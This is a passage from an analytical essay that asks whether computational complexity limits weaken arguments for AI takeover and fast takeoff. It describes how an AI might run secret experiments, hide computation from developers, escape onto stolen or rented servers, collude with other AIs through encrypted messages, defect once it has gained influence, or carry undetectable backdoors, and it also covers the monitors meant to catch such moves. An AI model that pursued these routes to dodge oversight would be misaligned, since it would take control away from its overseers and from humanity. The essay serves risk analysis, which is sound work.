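That one experiment can turn a hopeless plan into a plausible one. Suppose a machine needs 20 new proteins, and each design has an independent 50% chance of working. If the AI makes one version of each protein and assembles the machine without testing them, all 20 will work about once in a million attempts. If it first makes ten versions of each and tests all 200 at the same time, it has about a 98% chance of finding a working version of every protein. That chance would be lower if versions of the same protein tended to fail together, and the working proteins might still not function together in the machine.

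A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* argues on these grounds that asking whether an AI could succeed on its first try is the wrong test. The AI can gather more data and try again, probably needing far fewer attempts than people would, unless people have already contained it so well that it gets only one. Another commenter replies that the popular claim is about a single attempt. Both are right, since titotal's critique is strong against a plan that has to work without experiments but much weaker against one that allows a few dozen.

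In another part of their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*), Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could reduce the number of experiments it needs. It could extract more from existing data, run many quick but unreliable tests at once, or combine several tests and do the extra work of untangling the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

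They give the example of GPS satellites. Engineers built the satellites so that their clocks could run with or without a correction from Einstein's theory of relativity, so the system would have worked whether or not the correction was needed. This is a good strategy when there are only a few possibilities. If a design depends on 30 separate yes-or-no questions, there are about a billion combinations of answers, and a device that works for all of them may not exist.

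Their other examples also have limits. Einstein's supporters had good evidence for his theory before the 1919 eclipse observations, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But a fundamental theory has few adjustable parts, while a protein factory would have thousands that could interact in unexpected ways. Engineers build space probes that work on their first flight, but only after testing the components thoroughly on Earth.

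In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) accepts that these techniques could greatly speed up research but doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to explain why making a superintelligence safe is so hard, since some of a probe's defects show up only after launch, when nobody can fix them.

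Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because people must make the first dangerous AI safe without a second chance, although they normally solve hard problems by trying repeatedly. A superintelligence with a secret weapon would face the same difficulty. It may be far better than people at anticipating problems, but it may not get a second chance if its first open move against humanity fails.

### How experiments slow an AI down

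Experiments take time even when they go well. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei, who names data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of biology as the main obstacles to applying intelligence directly to biology. If a technology needed 20 two-week rounds of testing, development would take 40 weeks. The AI would also have to rent laboratories, hire staff and find an innocent explanation for the work.

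The AI might use its early results to speed up the later ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Suppose the first of the 20 rounds takes two weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, but no round can take less than a day because cells have to grow. The series would then take about six weeks. The Human Genome Project sped up in a similar way, and researchers mapped most of the genome in its last two years, but it still finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. titotal points out that a microscopic factory might make experiments much faster, but this doesn't help an AI that is still trying to build its first one.

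Without exact predictions, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes make mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as a protein that folds into the wrong shape and wastes a batch. Others could ruin the plan, for example if a laboratory worker becomes suspicious and reports the project, or a device malfunctions in public before the AI is ready. An AI can plan for mistakes it expects, but some of the dangerous ones will come from facts it doesn't know.

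### The risk of getting caught

titotal considers discovery the most important consequence. A plan that depends on secrecy becomes riskier with every experiment. If each experiment has an independent 2% chance of exposing the AI, ten experiments carry an 18% risk and 50 carry a 64% risk. If the chance is only 0.1% per experiment, 50 experiments carry a risk of about 5%. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by making each experiment more likely to attract attention, even if they catch very few of them.

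Secret computation can also give an AI away. A model that spent half its computing power on proteins instead of its assigned work would look slow next to its competitors. Its developers might replace it, or investigate the delay and discover the secret work. An AI running on stolen computers wouldn't have this problem, but it would first have to steal them without anyone noticing.

titotal suggests that watching for experiments by AI systems could be an important part of AI safety. Kraus proposes using cheap, fast language models to monitor a more capable AI's memory, messages and other output for signs of bad intentions. He also thinks that tighter security at biological laboratories would make it harder for an AI to start a pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a related measure in If Anyone Builds It's *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. Governments could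 require every laboratory that makes DNA to check that it isn't producing anything known to be dangerous. The authors add that extra time helps only if people use it to change course.

Monitoring works best when the experiments look unusual. But thousands of laboratories test new proteins for ordinary reasons, and companies want AI to help them do it. An AI that already runs a drug company's research could experiment openly and hide only how it planned to use some of the results.

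## Which takeover arguments stand without any intractable step?

An AI that already does much of a company's work may be able to gain power in ordinary ways, without inventing a secret weapon. Most well-known takeover arguments describe routes of this kind. Such an argument stands under strong complexity limits if none of the capabilities it requires depends on an intractable computation. If one does, but a slower or less reliable method could replace that computation, the argument still stands, but for a slower takeover. If no such method exists, the argument fails. An argument that stands may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to complexity.

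### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could produce such a lead: improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money.

Most takeover arguments survive strong complexity-theoretic limits at least partly. AI models already break into software without a general method for finding flaws, and a trader needs only slightly better guesses than other traders to make money. AI can be more persuasive than trained people on average, though it can't reliably steer one chosen official. Technology research would often have to wait for experiments, and so might some work on improving AI.

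Strategy is the most doubtful. According to the summary in Cold Takes, Bostrom's AI can ensure that it never attempts a takeover that people might detect and stop. No AI could guarantee this, because people's reactions depend partly on facts it can't observe, but it could still choose attempts that are likely to succeed. Bostrom's argument therefore still holds for a slower takeover, in which the AI makes mistakes and its rivals have more time to catch up.

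### Human ability in great numbers

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks whether AIs without superpowers could defeat humanity if they worked together. He assumes they have roughly the abilities of skilled people and run as hundreds of millions of copies. He deliberately leaves aside why they would want to defeat humanity.

In his main scenario, the AIs behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy, including in factories and armies. They then need somewhere to run where people can't switch them off. Human allies might rent servers and buy land for them in return for money or promises. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in a company's systems and use its computers for their own plans while appearing to work for it. From such a base they could earn money, build factories and collect weapons until people hesitated to attack them, as people now hesitate to attack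 many small countries.

Restricting the number of AIs would not remove the danger. If most of the world's computers were running other things, a single escaped AI could rent some of them, run copies of itself there, and use the copies to earn money to rent more.

This argument stands because none of its steps requires an intractable computation. Criminals and revolutionaries already recruit accomplices, hide their activities and seize territory. The argument's most questionable assumption is that AIs belonging to different companies would side with one another against people. Strong limits don't prevent this, and might make it easier, because overseers could not read messages that the AIs had properly encrypted. Overseers could still notice that the AIs were exchanging unreadable messages.

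### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) makes a more careful argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, giving each premise a rough probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
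| AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some AI in use seeks power in unintended ways and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

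Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

"Highly capable" means better than the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. An AI that is a superb hacker but only an average strategist would count. The AI also has to understand the benefits of power, but only about as well as people do. Carlsmith doesn't assume superintelligence, a sudden jump in ability or a single AI that rules the world. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to people even though no single human institution rules the world.

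None of the premises requires an intractable computation, so this argument stands too. Carlsmith warns that seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI might lack computing power, money or equipment, and it would face people with their own advanced AI.

### Losing control without a revolt

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways of losing control. One arises because trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than safety, and an AI could reduce it by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As AI gets better at improving such measures, society could gradually lose the ability to pursue what it actually cares about.

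In Christiano's other scenario, some AI systems learn during training that gaining influence helps them score well. They cooperate as long as cooperation benefits them. Then a war or disaster weakens human institutions, many systems stop cooperating at about the same time, and people can't regain control. Christiano's argument stands because the systems don't have to predict when the crisis will come, only recognise it when it does.

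*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does most work better or more cheaply, people lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them still more wealth.

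People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

The effect on governments isn't certain. Norway remained a democracy after oil revenue made the state less dependent on income taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, and a government with advanced AI might not.

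*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption. A war or a chip shortage could interrupt that progress, but strong limits give little reason to expect it to stop before AI can do the jobs people already do, since people face the same limits. The gradual argument only needs AI to do those jobs, so it stands, and it requires less from AI than any other argument discussed here.

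### When a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI could replace these people, a head of state could order systems that obey only him to seize power. The leaders of an AI company might secretly train systems to be loyal to them, then sell those systems to the army. A small group with exclusive access to superior AI might also use it for planning and hacking.

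Some people end up in charge, so this isn't strictly a takeover by AI. But it leaves the rest of humanity without power, and it doesn't require an intractable computation.

Strong limits may even help people plotting a takeover, because the computational hardness that keeps a bank's secrets safe could also hide their tampering with an AI. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who trains an AI to sort inputs into categories can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then flip the AI's answer by making a small change to an input. An inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the answers has no efficient way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover the loyalties of a complex agent, and an inspector who can examine the program itself may do better.

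| Argument | What AI must be able to do | Capability most in doubt under strong limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Greatly outperform people at strategy, research, hacking and other skills | Planning far ahead | Stands in a slower form |
| Karnofsky | Match skilled people, in huge numbers, and coordinate | None | Stands |
| Carlsmith | Beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, and plan | Planning, but about human level is enough | Stands |
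| Christiano | Pursue measurable goals well, and seek influence when it pays | None | Stands |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Do most work better or more cheaply than people | None | Stands |
| Davidson and colleagues | Replace soldiers and officials while obeying a few people | None | Stands |

### Does planning far ahead pay?

Long-range strategy is the capability most in doubt. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that AI will have little advantage in it. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and at least some parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But that AI would have to compete with people using their own powerful AIs for shorter tasks, such as designing a bridge or securing a network. To win, it would need a large advantage from planning years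 ahead.

Barak and Edelman think this advantage would be small because the world is chaotic. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely offsets about ten doublings, which extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

They doubt the kind of strategy they call "three-dimensional chess". A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. A company that followed such a plan would have to trust its AI blindly for years, and unexpected events would keep making parts of the plan useless.

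Training such a planner would also be difficult. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 1,000 actions succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so a system rewarded only at the end would rarely learn anything. Nobody can replay a political campaign the way a chess program can play millions of games and return to any position. Rewarding intermediate steps would help, but people would first have to know which steps were good.

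Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

This evidence is weak. Medical schools select students by grades, while voters and company boards also look for other qualities. In the same data, heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, about half the figure for large companies, so intelligence may matter more in larger organisations. We can also learn little from differences between Swedish men about a system far outside the human range.

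A commenter on the essay objects that AI needs only one successful long-term plan. Another disputes the essay's claim that scientists and engineers have short-term goals, since mathematicians sometimes follow a programme for years before anyone knows whether it will work. If AI became good at such programmes, it would have learned some long-range planning, though not against an opponent.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right, most people could still lose power. Companies would keep human chief executives because AI ones would be no better, but they could replace most of their workers with AI. A small number of people would then control the economy with AI's help, which is closer to the danger Davidson and colleagues describe than to rule by AI.

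### What forecasting contests can tell us

As with persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at predicting geopolitical events such as elections.

One piece of evidence against them is that in 2026 an AI won one of the seasonal cups run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Entrants estimate the chances of real events over a few months. In the summer of 2025 the best AI, from the British start-up Mantic, came eighth.

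A single win could be luck. If ten of 100 equally good entrants are AIs, an AI will win one contest in ten on average. A series of contests against trained teams on geopolitical questions alone would test the prediction better. The result is also weak evidence for or against Barak and Edelman's claim, since they expect AI's advantage to disappear over years, not months.

Forecasting accuracy also has a limit. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 60% scores 0.22, and 50% scores 0.25. Even a superintelligence that knew the exact chance would therefore score only slightly better than a competent person.

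Small advantages in forecasting can be valuable. If a bet costs 60 pence and pays £1 when an event happens, someone who knows that the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 pence, or about 17%. With enough such bets, an AI could become rich without knowing how any particular one would turn out. But a takeover that depends on a single event can't rely on averages.

### Adapting instead of predicting

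Long-range plans, like persuasion, may depend less on prediction if an AI can respond to events as they happen. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a maxim that Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, who hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, and he was too optimistic. A small push can have a large effect in an unstable system, but choosing the right push requires predicting its effect.

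Politics and business often allow a less ambitious kind of control. A company can enter a market, see how its rivals respond and change course. Suppose an AI and its human opponents compete in a series of contests over money, allies or territory. The AI has a 55% chance of winning each one, and the first side to get ten wins ahead takes control. Even if the AI never looks beyond the next contest, it takes control about 88% of the time.

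That takes about 76 contests on average, which gives people many chances to respond. If they used their own AI to reduce their opponent's chance of winning each contest to 51%, its chance of winning overall would fall to about 60%. They could also stop contests whose outcome would be hard to reverse.

This calculation supports part of Barak and Edelman's case. If success comes from handling one short task after another, people with good short-term AI can compete, but only if their AI works for them. Karnofsky worries that the AIs people rely on for help could join the other side. We can't determine from chaos or complexity theory whether they would.

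### Would an AI want power, and would people hand it over?

Heylighen argues that complexity is relevant to what an AI would want. Many takeover arguments assume that AIs with very different goals would all seek money, power and safety from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Heylighen replies that an AI devoted to a single goal, such as making paperclips, could never work out how to remove every obstacle to it. The obstacles would include termites, rust, nesting birds and every person alive, and each solution could cause new problems.

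Heylighen is right that no agent could compute the best way to remove all obstacles, but an agent can want more money without having examined every possible use for it. People and companies seek money and influence because experience suggests that they are usually useful. Heylighen calculates that a question has at least 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, yet language models write good ones in seconds without comparing them all.

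Heylighen adds that the models learn human values from the same writing that teaches them what is relevant, so they would never propose making paperclips out of people. This may make some bizarre goals less likely, but being able to tell what is relevant doesn't make a model kind. A skilled fraudster can ignore irrelevant details without caring about the victim. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, which is also evidence that learning from human writing doesn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

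Strong limits on intelligence also don't determine whether people would hand power over to AI. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would seize power if it brought them more food. Many people would want to use them anyway, especially in a pandemic or against a rival who was already using them. The chimpanzees could be useful in these ways without finding perfect solutions to anything.

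### More time and more mistakes

Strong limits improve people's chances. An AI that has to work by trial and error will take longer than one that could calculate its whole plan in advance, and it will make more errors, some of which people will notice. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a relatively weak system seeks power and gets caught. Disasters can change policy, as when nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in US nuclear power use.

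He still thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on warnings. Developers who punish an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will make fewer obvious mistakes, which could give the impression that developers have solved the problem. Some companies may also ignore the warnings because they want the profits or fear falling behind. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but people still haven't solved it.

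Strong limits weaken one of these reasons for doubt, because even a very capable AI would sometimes misjudge whether people would catch it. But an AI that was unsure could wait, which might help it if people meanwhile gave AI control of more factories, vehicles and weapons.

More time could also let people use weaker AIs to prepare for stronger ones. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world. People could use the earlier AIs to find software flaws and watch for suspicious behaviour. This would help if the earlier AIs were trustworthy, but otherwise people would have more enemies.

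Carlsmith's figures can illustrate how much strong limits might matter. The limits mainly affect the premise that power-seeking grows until nearly everyone has lost power. If they halve its probability from 40% to 20%, the overall risk falls from about 5% to 2.6%. If they also make it harder to check how an AI will behave in every situation, and so raise the probability that safe AI is much harder to build from 40% to 50%, the overall risk is 3.2%, which is below the original 5% but far from zero.

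Strong limits greatly reduce the chance of a sudden attack that depends on a long secret plan, because each mistake could expose the plan. They do much less against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People would have decades of warning in that scenario, but any company or country that kept people in charge of its decisions could lose out to competitors that didn't.

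## Which arguments for a fast takeoff stand?

If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in days instead of decades, people would have much less chance to catch its mistakes. The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for such a fast takeoff in 1965. He wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge added that each new mind might take less time to create than the one before.

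Naam objects that each increase in intelligence may take so much more work than the last that the process fizzles out.

### Naam's shrinking minds

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* starts from computational chemistry, where even the fastest and crudest approximations take a number of steps that grows with the square of the system's size. Suppose designing minds is similar, so that building a mind of intelligence y takes y² units of work, while a mind of intelligence x supplies x units. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it then supplies 2 units, enough to build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. Naam describes this successor as only 70% as intelligent as its designer in the original version of the post, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The next mind would have intelligence 1.19 and the one after that 1.09, so the series shrinks towards 1,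 the intelligence of the original team.

Branwen replies that this can't literally happen, because the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with almost no work. The rule also contradicts the story, because a team of intelligence 1 supplies 1 unit of work and so could never have built an AI of intelligence 2.

In Naam's updated post, the AI instead designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until the AI has doubled its original intelligence. These figures fit a rule in which a mind of intelligence x supplies 4x units of work, as the team must have done to build its AI. Under this rule, the AI's intelligence goes from 2 to 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

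A mind four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first AI could be dangerous even if, as Naam says, this is not a takeoff. Branwen points out that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require intelligence to grow forever. An AI could escape its operators' control even if its intelligence eventually stopped growing.

Branwen also objects that the model gives every generation the same amount of computing. If each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, an AI could rent or build more computers.

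### Keeping the work already done

Even with fixed hardware, the ceiling in Naam's updated model comes from another assumption, that every generation starts from nothing. The first AI does 8 units of work to build its successor, and 4 of them repeat what the human team had already done. Real engineers keep their code, data and results. If each AI adds its work to the existing total, the same rule for how much work a successor takes gives a very different series.

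| | Each AI starts from nothing | Each AI builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| AI built by people | 2 | 2 |
| First successor | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Second successor | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Third successor | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Long run | Approaches 4 | Gains almost 2 per generation, without limit |

To see what happens with other costs, let W be all the work that anyone has done so far, and suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of

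W = I^a.

A larger exponent a means that intelligence gets harder to increase. If a mind of intelligence I does I units of work per unit of time, then dW/dt = I. Differentiating the first equation gives dW/dt = a·I^(a−1)·dI/dt, and setting the two expressions equal gives

dI/dt = I^(2−a) / a.

The table shows how long a mind would take to improve tenfold, and then tenfold again. The unit of time is how long a mind of intelligence 1 takes to do one unit of work.

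| Total work needed | Growth | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √I (a = ½) | Explosive | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| I (a = 1) | Exponential | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| I² (a = 2) | Linear | 18 | 180 |
| I³ (a = 3) | Slowing, but unlimited | About 150 | About 15,000 |
| e^I | Roughly the logarithm of time | About 2,500 | About 3 × 10⁴¹ |

When a is below 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, so it must stop describing reality before then. When a is between 1 and 2, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Naam is right that there is no explosion if difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, but growth would still continue steadily without a ceiling. If difficulty grew exponentially, progress would almost stop.

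Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* turns this into an equation that gives exponential growth, but the thesis doesn't specify the constant that sets the growth rate, so intelligence could double every week or every century.

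### Why complexity theory doesn't supply the exponent

A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues for slow growth. If intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it will be roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. The author admits that nobody can know this for sure, but argues that the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion.

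Chess is an awkward example because whether its returns diminish depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. But every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential in odds. The exponent a depends on the scale in the same way. A graph in Naam's second post on the subject avoids the problem by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research, but then the growth curve doesn't show how well an AI could plan a coup or run a company.

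Training even a small neural network to fit its data as well as possible is NP-hard in general, yet companies train enormous networks with approximate methods. An AI may likewise be able to improve itself without searching through every possible design, in which case strong limits on that search would not determine how much computation self-improvement takes. The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how quickly research produces better approximate methods, and we have no theorem that predicts this.

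The historical evidence for a fast takeoff is mixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. In AI, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700, but the number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments also grew quickly.

Besides the exponent, the model leaves out experiments, training data and chip shortages. It treats intelligence as a single number and assumes that AI does all the work and that improvement is continuous.

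### How long does each round take?

In practice, improvements come in rounds, and each round takes time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that design the chips they run on. If they took two years to double the chips' speed, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. Their speed would become infinite after four years.

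Naam uses the chip company Intel as a counterexample. Intel uses better chips to design better chips, yet for decades the time it took chip speed to double stayed roughly constant. But Intel's engineers didn't think twice as fast each time chip speed doubled, as Solomonoff's researchers would.

A more serious problem with Solomonoff's story is that some steps can't get much shorter. Suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings would take just under four years, and the rest would come once a month. That is extremely fast exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves more generally that if rounds have a minimum length, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

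The time each round of improvement takes varies enormously. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software through which it uses tools in seconds, but without changes to the AI itself, those gains would probably soon run out. In the essay's most plausible scenario, progress accelerates as AI takes over research, settles into faster exponential growth and eventually levels off.

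### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computers for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than the AI improved.

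They estimate the feedback by multiplying three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- **The return to research** compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if they need less computing to train a model of the same ability. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
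- **The effect of efficiency on ability** uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency increases by a factor of about 2.7.
- **The effect of ability on research** is the percentage by which research effort increases for each extra point on the index. Nobody has measured this directly.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues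 conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI speeds up Anthropic staff's work by a factor of about 1.55, which is less than 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would pass it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

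If research effort and efficiency triple together, a in the growth equation is about 1, on the border between exponential and explosive growth. This would matter most if AI did all the research and doubling its efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers, because a small measurement error could then change the forecast from steady growth to an explosion. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their own estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

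### A quarter of the work, but less than twice the pace

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude did not work entirely without people in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be evaluating work done by AI.

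The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

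Counting lines of code also overstates the gain. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more research, and people still have to review it.

Choosing which problems to work on may be harder to automate than writing code, since Anthropic leaves that choice to its most senior employees. Models are making some progress on this too. When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and a single decision is easier than the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents.

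In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Clark's estimate is compatible with these lower ones, because an AI could build its successor without doing so any faster than people would. An AI could also speed up research considerably without taking it over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's February risk report overlooked this possibility.

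### Why an acceleration could fizzle out

AI may improve one part of its own development very quickly and then get stuck on the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing but can't improve the other, training will still need about half as much computing as before. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of that chip.

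Computing power could be the main bottleneck to a fast takeoff. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers will mostly wait for the same computers. Some better algorithms also show their full advantage only in very large training runs, so an AI on fixed hardware might invent excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them.

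Revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. But this feedback is slower than rewriting software, and it depends on factories, electricity and public consent. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and that repetition and waste will increase as companies add agents and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues list similar obstacles, but according to the METR note, the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them.

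An acceleration could also be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become far better at improving algorithms while its political judgement hardly changed. Skills might still spread to other areas, for example if an AI searching for better algorithms found one that could learn any new task from a few examples.

### Three kinds of takeoff

Complexity limits don't undermine the argument that large numbers of fast AIs doing AI research could greatly speed up progress. These AIs would only have to do the work human researchers already do, and nobody has ever needed a general solution to an NP-hard problem to improve an AI. The argument also holds without an intelligence explosion. A constant tenfold speed-up over research by people alone would bring a decade of progress each year.

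A self-sustaining acceleration on existing hardware also remains possible under strong limits. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a "software singularity", in which each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last until returns eventually worsen, and a "software fizzle", in which each doubling takes longer. We can't infer from strong limits which to expect, because they don't determine how quickly good ideas get harder to find. But Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable, whether or not the hardness conjectures are true.

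Strong limits weaken the scenario in which an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few hours. The AI would need to improve the quality of its thinking greatly without new hardware or long experiments. It could not guarantee finding the best design by searching through all of them, so a version of the scenario that relies on a perfect design fails. There is also no general method for predicting a program's behaviour from its text, so the AI would have to limit itself to changes it could analyse or test new versions by running them.

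If an AI needed 100 improvements that each built on the one before and took a day to train and test, it would need more than three months, however many copies it ran. The AI might find some large gains in its first few hours, for example by fixing wasteful code. Nobody can rule out a chain of such gains, but the argument for a fast takeoff depends on them continuing all the way to superintelligence.

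The argument for an overnight takeoff therefore supports only a slower one, in which improvement takes months or years. That gives people more time to respond, but less than it seems, because AI could also speed up research. If a company's AI made its research ten times as fast, a rival or regulator three months behind would have missed what used to be two and a half years of progress.
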